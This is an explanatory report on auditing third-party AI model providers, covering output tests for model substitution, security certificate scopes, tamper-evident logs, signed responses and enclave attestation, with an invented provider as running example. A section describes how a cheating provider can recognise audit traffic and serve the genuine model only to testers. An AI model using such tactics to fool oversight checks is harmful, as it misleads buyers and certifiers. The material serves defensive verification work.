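The tester does not know the provider's temperature, and a wrong guess shifts every score. API-TAIL therefore tries 151 temperatures, from 0.30 to 1.80, and picks the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. Mei and colleagues call this temperature alignment. It also partly corrects for other legitimate settings, such as default instructions. Swapping a tenth of the answers shifts the chosen temperature only slightly. In one experiment it moved from about 0.50 to 0.57, and enough of the swapped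 answers still stood out.

The test then counts the answers with scores above 3. An honest batch of 200 should in theory contain about 0.3 of them, but in practice it contains more because changing the temperature cannot fully reproduce the effects of the other settings. To set a threshold that allows for this, the tester runs its own copy under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits for each. For every configuration, it finds the count that honest audits exceed no more than 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these counts.

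The thresholds were between 5 and 8. At a threshold of 5, the test flags any provider with at least six high scores. A provider that swaps a tenth of its answers swaps about 20 in a batch of 200, so the test can catch it even if only six of those score high.

Alignment matters because it keeps the threshold low. When Mei and colleagues fitted the temperature by maximum likelihood, the more usual method, the threshold for long answers from one model rose from 5 to 10, and power fell from 0.69 to 0.06. Without any alignment, power fell to zero in three of their four main experiments.

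### What API-TAIL catches

Mei and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two open models that many companies sell through OpenRouter. They requested short answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and long answers of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. They measured the false-alarm rate on real answers from 26 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer a model) that they classed as honest. The highest rate at any endpoint was 0.069. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a brief check of the temperature setting, so the 26 could in principle include a cheat.

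API-TAIL's power to detect cheating was measured on artificial mixtures of answers from the advertised model and real API answers from cheaper or older models. The table shows how often API-TAIL flagged these mixtures when a tenth of the answers came from the substitute.

| Model sold | Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
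|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
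| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 200 requests, the test's power is at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and answer length. All three exceptions involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. When this model came from its developer's own platform, the test almost never caught it in long answers. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped, power rose only to 0.07. The test caught the same model fairly easily in long answers when it came from another provider, so how a company runs the substitute seems to matter as much as which model it is.

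The older tests did much worse in the same study. Both had a power of 0.00 over 200 requests with short answers when a tenth of the answers came from the main substitute for each model. The researchers who ran this comparison also designed the rival method. They adapted both older tests and calibrated them to accept the same long list of honest configurations. They also ran the MMD test in nearly its original form, with ten answers per prompt, and still got 0.00 against two substitutes at substitution rates of up to 25%. Cai and colleagues, who had no rival test to promote, reached a similar conclusion about the MMD test. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

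The older MMD test is still useful for closed models such as GPT or Claude, which many unofficial resellers sell. API-TAIL and the rank-based test both need the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for these models. The MMD test needs only a sample of genuine answers, which a tester can buy from the official API. It is also a sensible check for complete swaps, because Mei and colleagues report results for substitution rates of up to 25%, and temperature alignment might hide part of the difference if every answer came from the substitute.

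### Deciding which providers count as honest

API-TAIL's false-alarm rate depends on its list of acceptable configurations. When Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations that discourage repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits, up from 3.5% with the full list. A certifier that omitted a common configuration could therefore wrongly accuse the model's own developer of cheating.

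The list can also be too broad. Mei and colleagues included versions with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so their test allows some quantization that a buyer might consider cheating. A certifier would have to decide which of these versions a provider may sell under the model's name, put that in its standard, and calibrate the test to match.

Whether some flags are false alarms depends on what the provider promised. One endpoint openly adds instructions to every request, and API-TAIL flagged it in 99% of long-answer audits, even though the list included a default instruction. Four Gemma endpoints that use 4-bit weights and document no added instructions had flag rates of 2% to 36% on long answers. If a provider disclosed the change and the standard allows it, the certifier should add that configuration to the list and rerun the calibration.

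### False alarms and retests

Suppose a provider swaps a tenth of its answers, and each audit has a 69% chance of catching it. One audit then misses it 31% of the time, and three independent audits all miss it about 3% of the time (0.31³). Repeating the audit works well when misses are mostly due to chance, but it does not help when the test cannot detect the difference, as with long answers from the Qwen developer's older model.

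Repetition also produces more false alarms. A certifier that tests nine honest endpoints every month runs 108 audits a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.069 per audit, it would raise about seven false flags a year. This is an upper limit, because 0.069 was the rate at the worst endpoint. The rates for all nine Gemma endpoints on long answers add up to 0.081 per monthly round, or about one false flag a year. About 85% of these false flags would fall on the provider with the worst endpoint.

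A false flag is serious if an honest company loses its certificate over it, so a certifier should retest before imposing any penalty. If it acts only after two flags in a row, the upper limit on mistaken penalties falls from seven a year to about one every two years. In the combination with a power of 0.69, the chance of catching the cheat also falls, to 48%. Doubling the retest to 400 requests raises its power to 0.93, so the two audits together catch the cheat about 64% of the time. A provider that keeps cheating faces another audit the next month.

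These calculations assume that false flags happen by chance. If a provider's unusual but legitimate settings caused the flag, a retest will probably flag the provider again. The certifier should therefore also ask the provider for its settings, reproduce them on its own copy of the model, and check whether the excess of high scores disappears.

The audits are cheap to run. Mei and colleagues' most expensive audit cost 15.5 cents in API charges and took about eight minutes on one GPU. At that rate, 108 audits would cost about $17 and take 14 hours of GPU time. Staff time to investigate the flags would cost far more.

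### Providers that recognise the test

All these figures assume that the provider treats the tester like any other customer. A provider that recognises an audit can answer it with the genuine model and keep giving everyone else a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues point out that well-known benchmark questions are particularly easy to recognise, and that a provider could also use the cheaper model for fewer answers whenever it suspects an audit.

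The Kimi verifier uses published prompts so that anyone can repeat most of its checks. This works well for finding mistakes by providers that want to run the model properly, but poorly for catching deliberate cheating, because a provider can prepare for prompts it has already seen. A certifier could publish its method and old prompts while keeping the next set secret. Outsiders could then check past results without helping providers prepare for future audits.

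A provider can also recognise a test from its pattern of requests. The MMD test normally needs about ten requests per prompt, and ten identical requests in a row do not look like ordinary use. The rank-based test and API-TAIL send each prompt once. Both use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and API-TAIL adds code and mathematics. An audit is even harder to recognise when it is run without notice, at irregular times and from ordinary customer accounts.

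API-TAIL does not need a set of genuine answers to each prompt, so the tester can write new prompts for every audit. With its customers' permission, a marketplace might also score answers they have already received. The provider would then have no separate test to recognise, but the marketplace would need a threshold calibrated on similar prompts.

A provider that knows the method could make detection harder by choosing which requests to swap. Zhu and colleagues say they did not try their test against such a provider. Mei and colleagues simulated cheating by swapping answers at random, so API-TAIL probably has less power against a more selective provider than the table suggests. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test reliably catches a determined cheat, and they see more promise in remote attestation, which needs the provider's cooperation.

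### What the answers cannot reveal

API-TAIL calculates its scores from the returned text and the tester's copy of the model, so two providers that return the same text get the same scores, even if one of them stores every prompt or serves forbidden customers. The tester also cannot tell from the text which country the machine is in, or whether the provider ran the model itself or passed the request to a subcontractor that runs it in the same way. Certifying any of this requires evidence from inside the provider's business.

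## What does a certificate cover, and what falls outside it?

A certificate covers only what is listed in its scope, which the provider usually proposes. A provider can therefore hold a valid certificate while sending customers' requests to a company that no auditor has examined. Of the four established schemes, only FedRAMP requires a provider to warn customers before it starts doing this, and those notices go to federal agencies.

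To find out whether a certificate covers a particular answer from a model, a buyer has to check which systems, places, subcontractors, properties and dates are in its scope. For example, an invented provider called Fernhill sells access to an open model from one data centre in Dublin. Auditors examined the data centre between January and June, and Fernhill shows the result on its marketplace listing. In August it runs short of GPUs and starts forwarding requests to a relay with no certificate whenever its own machines are full. About a tenth of all requests go to the relay, but the answers still come from Fernhill's address.

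### Systems and places

ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 let the provider decide much of what the auditor examines. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the provider writes a scope statement saying which parts of its business the certificate covers. Fernhill's might read "operation of the Dublin data centre". In a second document, the statement of applicability, the provider lists the security controls it uses and justifies leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's annex. The provider must also consider how the certified part depends on outsiders, so a good certifier would ask about the relay, but the certificate would still mention only the data centre.

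In a SOC 2 examination, the provider's management describes its own system, and an independent accountant judges the description and the controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for the description in *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025) and publishes separate criteria for the controls.

FedRAMP and PCI DSS start from the data instead. FedRAMP used to have each provider draw an authorisation boundary around its service. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) replaces that boundary with a requirement to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect the data's security. If Fernhill had federal customers, the relay would be in scope because it handles their prompts. But Fernhill would apply the requirement itself, and an assessor would have to notice if it left the relay out.

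PCI DSS applies to the cardholder data environment, meaning the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and anything with unrestricted access to them. It also applies to other systems that could affect the security of the data. A company can shrink this scope by isolating the card systems from the rest of its network, which is called segmentation. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a system is out of scope only if an attacker who took it over still could not endanger card data. Without adequate segmentation, the whole network is in scope. Even then, the assessor may examine a representative sample of machines instead of every one.

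A legitimate assessment can have a narrow scope. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO) collects airline ticket data, some of which include card details. ATPCO's *Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2025), the summary that companies give customers after a PCI assessment, covers its mainframe environment and excludes most of its other systems. It names Ensono as the mainframe's host but lists only one location, ATPCO's head office in Virginia, so a customer would have to ask where the mainframe is.

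### Subcontractors

SOC 2 offers two ways to handle a subcontractor. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the subcontractor's controls, and the results appear in section four of the report, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Under the carve-out method, the provider leaves those controls out of the description and the testing, as the audit firm Schellman explains. The auditor checks only whether the provider monitors the subcontractor appropriately. The inclusive method requires the subcontractor to cooperate with the audit, and Lorraine says in *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* that it is "not commonly used".

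A carve-out would still let a careful reader of Fernhill's next report learn that an outside company answers some of the requests and that Fernhill's auditor did not test that company. But Fernhill would first have to treat the relay as a "subservice organization". Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* reserves the term for suppliers whose controls are necessary for the provider to meet its audit criteria. A relay that reads a tenth of all prompts should qualify in any audit of confidentiality. Fernhill might argue that the relay is only spare capacity, and the auditor can dispute this only if it knows the relay exists.

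PCI DSS matters here only if Fernhill's customers put card data in their prompts. It requires a company to check its suppliers' compliance status at least once a year, but the suppliers do not all have to be compliant. However, a supplier that performs a required control on the company's behalf must show that it meets that requirement. There is an exception for suppliers that only pass along encrypted card data and have no access to the keys. An AI relay could not use this exception, because it decrypts each request.

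FedRAMP requires the provider to document how it uses each outside resource within the scope, why it needs that resource, and what it does to reduce the risk to federal data. By contrast, an ISO statement of applicability can show that Fernhill has a procedure for managing suppliers without naming any of them.

### Dates

A SOC 2 Type I report assesses whether controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Type II is much stronger evidence, but Fernhill's report for January to June does not cover August, when the overflow began.

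The other schemes also leave gaps between assessments. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit about once a year, so the relay could operate for most of a year before an auditor returned. ATPCO's assessor gathered evidence from June 1 to August 29, 2025, and customers rely on the result until the next assessment. PCI DSS requires service providers to confirm their scope every six months and after any significant change, according to WithPCI's *12.5.2.1 Additional requirement for service providers only*, but the provider does this check itself, and the requirement does not oblige it to send customers a new attestation.

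FedRAMP deals with changes between assessments through notices. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by how much they could affect customers:

- Routine changes, such as adding capacity to meet demand, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes, such as adding a model to an AI service that is already approved, need notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes.
- Transformative changes, such as bringing in a critical outside service that handles much of the information, need notice at least 30 business days before the provider starts.

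Fernhill would choose the category itself. It would not have to notify anyone if it classified the relay as extra capacity, but that classification would be hard to defend. One of FedRAMP's examples of a transformative change is an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as integrating a new third-party service. Fernhill would also have to record its reasoning and show it to FedRAMP on request, so a classification chosen for convenience could harm it later. In an emergency, a provider may make the change first and send the notices afterwards.

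### Would a buyer find out about the relay?

The table assumes that Fernhill reports honestly under each scheme.

| Scheme | Where to look | What a buyer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | System description in the Type II report | Nothing from the January–June report. The next one should disclose the relay if it counts as a subservice organization. |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certificate and statement of applicability | Nothing about the relay, though the scope statement shows that the certificate covers only the data centre. |
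| FedRAMP | Change notices and certification package | Federal agencies should hear 30 business days in advance. Other buyers may hear nothing. |
| PCI DSS | List of third parties in the attestation | Nothing until the next attestation, and nothing then if no card data reach the relay. |

A buyer who sees only a badge on the marketplace would not learn what the certificate covers under any of the schemes. That information is in documents the buyer has to request, and an agent choosing between providers is unlikely to request them. PCI DSS expects providers to give customers the attestation on request. It also warns that being on a card brand's list of compliant companies does not prove that a provider's assessment covered the controls a particular customer relies on. A marketplace could solve part of this problem by publishing the assessment's scope next to the badge.

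### What security certificates do not examine

Fernhill could also pass every security check after swapping the advertised model for a smaller one in its own data centre, since the locks, the firewall and the staff's access rights would not change. SOC 2 comes closest to covering such a swap. arc42's *SOC 2* lists five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, so an auditor could in principle test a promise about which model answers requests. But the category is optional, and the provider would have to make the promise specific enough to test. PCI DSS protects card data, which a model swap does not endanger. FedRAMP treats an added model as a fairly minor change if federal data don't go to any new service.

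Customer screening has a similar gap. Security standards require a provider to control access to accounts, which is different from knowing who the customers are. Fernhill can check that a request carries a valid key without knowing who bought the key. It can protect a forbidden workload just as well as a legitimate one. Good confidentiality controls may make forbidden uses harder to spot, because they limit which employees can look at customers' data.

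A certificate can therefore be truthful even if its holder substitutes models or serves barred customers. Certifiers that want to limit such conduct need separate requirements for it, such as a list of acceptable model configurations and a rule about whose identity the provider must check. They could also list what they did not examine, as the PCI attestation form already does for services that the assessor left out. A similar section in a marketplace certificate could include the entry "model identity: not examined", which would prevent buyers from reading too much into a security badge.

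### Certificates that lapse when the system changes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for outdated audit findings. It covers developers of the most advanced models, whose systems change so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks". Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, at regular intervals. Major changes and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour.

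Fernhill's certificate might then rest on the assumption that its own machines in Dublin answer every request. The first overflow request would make that assumption false and the certificate invalid, but the certifier would still have to find out. If the relay ran the same model in the same way, tests of the answers would not reveal it, so the certifier would need an honest report from Fernhill or a monitor on the traffic leaving the data centre.

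The main drawback is constant recertification. FedRAMP came close to this when it required providers to get permission before making a significant change. Getting permission could take three to four months, according to Ignyte, a compliance company. At that speed, a provider that made one such change every month would always have three or four applications open, and customers would get each improvement at least three months late.

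FedRAMP began letting providers replace these requests with notices in February 2026. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the old requirement as one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their cloud services, though it gives no figures to support this judgement. A provider facing slow approvals can leave the certified version unchanged and improve the one it sells to everybody else, so in an AI marketplace the certified service might run an older model.

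A strict rule also gives providers a reason to hide changes. Fernhill would lose its certificate the day it reported the relay, but would keep it until somebody found out if it said nothing. Certifiers could reduce this problem by suspending only the claims that a change affects. They would suspend the claims about location and confidentiality if a provider began sending customers' prompts to a new recipient, but nothing if it added servers in the same building. They would also need to penalize unreported changes much more heavily than reported ones. FedRAMP's three categories are a reasonable starting point, although a marketplace where model identity matters would have to treat a change of model more seriously than FedRAMP does.

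### Trust data that agents can read

An agent that picks a provider for each request needs the certificate's contents in a form it can check quickly. *APIX Core* (Rehfeld, 2026) proposes a global index of services with such data. The document is one person's internet draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on December 17, 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

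The index would give each organisation a level from O-0, for no checks, to O-5, for a completed audit such as SOC 2 Type II or ISO/IEC 27001. Each service would get a level from S-0 to S-4, depending on whether it responds, matches its specification, remains stable and passes a security review. The index would also record how reliably each service responds. Sellers could not set their own levels. In Rehfeld's example, an agent accepts only services with at least O-2 and S-2, a successful check within the past hour, 99% uptime over 30 days and no current run of failures.

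Even the O-2 requirement would be useful. It means someone has confirmed the company's registration number, which would exclude nearly all the shadow APIs Zhang and colleagues identified.

The higher levels are less precise than they look. An organisation's level applies to all its services, so an audit of Fernhill's Dublin data centre could give O-5 to a second service that Fernhill runs entirely through the relay. Fernhill could also submit its audit certificate directly and skip the review of its operations that O-4 requires. The index would have to record the certificate's scope and expiry date, which a careful buyer needs, but an agent that follows Rehfeld's example would compare levels and uptime without checking the scope.

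The overflow arrangement could even improve Fernhill's record. When Fernhill's own machines are full, the relay keeps the service responding, so uptime rises as more requests are handled outside the certificate's scope. The index would not detect a change of model either. An earlier version of the draft, Rehfeld's *API Index (APIX)* (2026), forbids the index to include the content of services' responses.

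A more detailed record could tie each certificate to one service address and list the model, the locations and every company that may receive a request. An agent could then refuse any provider that forwards prompts to an uncertified company. This is technically feasible, and FedRAMP already requires providers to publish change notices in a machine-readable format. But somebody must keep every field accurate. If Fernhill left the relay off the list of recipients, an agent that relied on the list would still send Fernhill its data.

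## What can audit records prove?

Suppose Fernhill's certifier asks for a record of where each request went in August, and Fernhill sends a file in which every line reads "Dublin". The certifier needs to know whether anyone changed the file later, whether each line was true when Fernhill wrote it, and whether Fernhill recorded every request. Cryptography can expose later changes with very little computation. It is harder to establish whether each line was true, which usually takes special hardware or a signature from someone other than Fernhill. No record can show by itself that it is complete, but a certifier can test it for gaps.

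### Detecting later changes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A log can use hashes to tie its entries together in a chain. Each new link is the hash (H) of the previous link and the new entry:

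chain(n) = H(chain(n − 1), entry(n))

If Fernhill alters entry 5, link 5 and every later link change. Fernhill could recompute them all, so the chain is useful only if somebody else holds a copy of a later link. A certifier that receives the newest link every night can tell a year later whether Fernhill has rewritten any entry covered by those links.

Checking one old entry this way is slow, because the checker has to recompute every link after it. In a log of 2^20 entries (1,048,576), that can take about a million hashes, or 34 MB. A Merkle tree needs far fewer. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. For four entries A, B, C and D:

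root = H(H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)))

To prove that C is in the log, Fernhill supplies H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, combines the result with H(D), combines that with the hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root. The supplied hashes form an inclusion proof, which contains one hash for each level of the tree. A log of 2^20 entries has 20 levels, so the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

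A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version, in the same order. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The old root is the hash of the new tree's left half, so Fernhill supplies the hash of the right half. The checker combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. Other sizes need more hashes, but only about 20 for a log of a million entries.

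A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show each to different people. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that no single client's checks can rule this out. Clients or outside witnesses have to compare the roots they received.

All these proofs can be produced for false entries too. If Fernhill logs a relayed request as "Dublin", an inclusion proof shows only that the entry is in the log.

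### Certificate Transparency and the Fina case

Certificate Transparency uses public logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A website certificate is a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for who controls a web address. The logs were created in response to a 2011 attack in which hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that several independent organisations now run the logs, and that many browsers reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have recorded it.

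Some browsers refuse any certificate that an authority has left out of the logs, which greatly helps to keep the logs complete. An AI marketplace could copy this rule by paying providers only for requests with a logged receipt.

The logs give the owner of an address a chance to notice a wrongly issued certificate, but they do not prevent one from being issued. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. An attacker who had one of these certificates and its private key, and who could intercept traffic from devices that trusted Fina, could have impersonated the service to those devices.

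Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but could not verify Fina's statement that the private keys had never left Fina's control. Of the lists of trusted authorities kept by Microsoft, Apple, Chrome, Mozilla and Android, only Microsoft's included Fina.

Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour. The other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months. The certificates were in the public logs, yet the first public report that Cloudflare lists came on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate.

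Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, since it runs some of these logs and a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. But its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The system also lacked good filters and produced more alerts than staff could review by hand, so the company had not switched them on for all its own domains. Staff then misjudged two reports sent through its programme for reporting security flaws. A post on a public mailing list reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later.

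Someone monitoring the certificate authority instead of the address might have found the certificates more easily. A public *Incident Report* traced several of them to an issuer called Fina RDC 2020. According to Unmitigated Risk, that issuer had only about 201 unexpired certificates, few enough for one person to read.

The discovery also took some luck, because most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 accept certificates that are not in a log, and a malicious authority could have kept the ones that were discovered out of the logs. A marketplace that sets up its own log should therefore decide who reads it, what triggers an alert and who must respond.

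### Who can see the records?

Customers cannot monitor records they have no access to. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a US panel of government and industry experts, counts 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

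The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of mailbox access which Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The activity could have passed for normal and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16.

Few, if any, of the other victims had paid for the log. Microsoft switched it on for them afterwards, but the log held no data from before then, so they could not see what the hackers had already done. The Commerce Department first heard that the hackers had entered its accounts on June 21, but later records put the date of entry at June 6. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the log too.

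Microsoft's own records also had gaps. It investigated 46 hypotheses about the stolen key, and nine months later still did not know how the hackers had got it. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also made several recommendations about records:

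- Cloud companies should stop charging extra for security logs.
- Every access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud company itself, should produce a log entry that the customer can read for at least six months.
- Companies should keep records of access to signing keys for as long as each key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

Free logs would not have been enough for every organisation. The Board heard that few analysed the mailbox log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. Most buyers in an AI marketplace would struggle too, so the marketplace or the certifier would have to monitor the logs for them.

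### Testing a record for gaps

The Board also recommended that cloud companies record every login token they issue and reject any token that is not in the record. This would have exposed the forged tokens, because Microsoft had never issued them. A certifier can similarly compare Fernhill's billing records with its Dublin log. If customers paid for a million requests in August and the log contains 900,000, Fernhill either sent the other 100,000 elsewhere or failed to log them. Fernhill's payments to other AI companies might show which.

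A certifier can also buy answers anonymously and check that each request appears in the log. If Fernhill leaves out a share f of its requests at random, the probability that n test requests reveal at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of requests are missing from the log, 30 test requests will reveal a gap about 96% of the time. This works only if Fernhill cannot recognise the test requests. The test also does not show whether the log entries are true, since Fernhill could log every request and write "Dublin" beside each one even if that is false.

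### Signed responses

A record is more likely to be truthful if the party that signs it has less reason to lie. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that ties each answer to the request that produced it. The buyer sends a request with a random number attached. The signer hashes the request and the answer, signs the two hashes together, and returns the signature with the answer. The buyer's software hashes the request it sent and the answer it received, compares both hashes with the signed ones, and checks that the signature belongs to someone the buyer trusts.

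Many services send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the hash of the request, and the signer signs the last link. If a relay drops, alters or reorders a piece, the last link the buyer computes won't match the signed one.

The value of the signature depends on who signs. If the model's developer signs, the buyer can detect a relay that edits the answer or substitutes another model's, because the relay cannot forge the developer's signature. A relay with permission to change answers, for example to remove personal data, can add a signed receipt for each change. But if Fernhill signs its own answers, the signature only stops it from later denying that it sent them. Guan says that AEX does not prove which model weights ran or that nobody added hidden instructions. Developers would also have to agree to sign, and they have little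 reason to sign for resellers they have barred.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip, rather than the provider, supplies the evidence about the software. The chip hashes the software it loads into an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. It then signs a statement containing this hash, which is called the measurement.

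*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a relay built around an enclave. It works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the relay's source code and build instructions, and enters the release in a public log.
2. The buyer, or the buyer's coding agent, reviews the code, builds it and saves the measurement.
3. At the start of a session, the buyer's software sends the enclave a random number.
4. The enclave returns a signed statement with its measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
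5. The buyer's software checks that the signature traces back to the hardware vendor and that the other values match. Only then does it send the prompt.
6. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to a destination on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged. The operator's ordinary software handles logins and billing, and sees token counts but no text.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement, and the certificate's hash prevents the operator from connecting the buyer to a different machine. In tests, AEGIS blocked every attack tried, including altered commands, swapped software packages and searches for passwords.

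Attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is harmless, so somebody has to read it. AEGIS keeps the part that handles prompts to 851 lines to make that easier. In a test version with ten planted flaws, OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. A malicious operator would probably hide a flaw more carefully.

AEGIS protects the live session but does not give the buyer a receipt to show a certifier later. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) adds one. The buyer sends each request with rules stating which destinations are permitted, when the relay may use a backup and what prices the buyer accepts. The enclave follows these rules and signs a record of every attempt, the token counts, the charge and a hash of the answer.

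A Fernhill customer could use this to allow requests to go to Dublin first, and to the outside relay only if Dublin timed out. Fernhill could not then send a request straight to the relay and still produce a valid record. When Wang and Tian deleted the failed first attempt from the record of a permitted switch, the buyer's software rejected the record.

The enclave calculates the charge from the prices that the buyer accepted:

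charge = [input price × (input tokens − cached tokens) + cached price × cached tokens + output price × output tokens] / 1,000,000

Suppose the prices per million tokens are $3 for input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. A request with 10,000 input tokens, 4,000 of them cached, and 2,000 output tokens costs (18,000 + 1,200 + 30,000) / 1,000,000 = $0.0492. But the token counts come from the company that runs the model, so if that company inflates them, the enclave will sign an inflated charge.

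Similarly, both relay designs can establish where a prompt went but not which model answered it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running the model inside the enclave. The model's owner uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the test questions, both encrypted, so neither has to show them to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking hashes of the model and the test to the score. When customers later use the model, the enclave checks that its hash matches the audited one and signs a statement with each answer. This is much stronger evidence against substitution than the output tests described earlier, and it works even if the weights are secret.

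### What attestation costs

| Design | Measured cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Signed responses (Guan) | 0.5 to 1.5 ms to verify an answer (median) | One computer, simulated model |
| AEGIS relay (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*) | 5.7 ms per small request (median), plus 12 ms per session | Amazon enclave, local stand-in for the model |
| Signed route record (Wang and Tian) | 0.44 ms per request (95th percentile) | One computer, no enclave |
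| Model in an enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | 2.2 times the price per token of the same processor cores without an enclave | Amazon enclave, small Llama model, no GPU |

The delays from signatures and attested relays are too small to matter for most buyers, since a model usually takes a second or more to answer. The protection in AEGIS adds 2.0 ms to the 3.7 ms added by an ordinary relay running the same code. The delay is longer for large requests, and AEGIS adds 183 ms to one of 4 MB. Wang and Tian completed 30 live requests through an Amazon enclave but did not measure how much the enclave slowed each one.

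Running the model in an enclave was far too expensive in this prototype. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU, and the enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times the cost, but that figure matches its price for a processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times, but they did not test this.

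### What the buyer must still trust

All three enclave prototypes ran on Amazon's hardware, so their buyers have to trust Amazon's design and signing keys. Researchers have broken the protections of several other enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so that a false result from one would stand out. But then breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the model and the test questions.

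AEGIS also relies on certificate authorities to confirm that it has reached the real model provider. If an authority that the enclave trusts made the same mistake as Fina and issued a certificate to an impostor, the enclave would accept it. The enclave could avoid this by accepting only the provider's own key, but then the relay would stop working whenever the provider changed its key, until the operator published a new version.

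If only the certifier checks the attestation, Fernhill could run one attested machine for the certifier's visit and send customers to other machines. The buyer's software therefore has to check the attestation in every session and refuse to send anything if the check fails. A certifier could make this easier by reviewing the code once and publishing the approved measurement.

### Detailed records and customer privacy

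The most useful record for a certifier would contain every prompt, answer and destination. Customers would reasonably object, because their prompts may contain source code, medical details or passwords.

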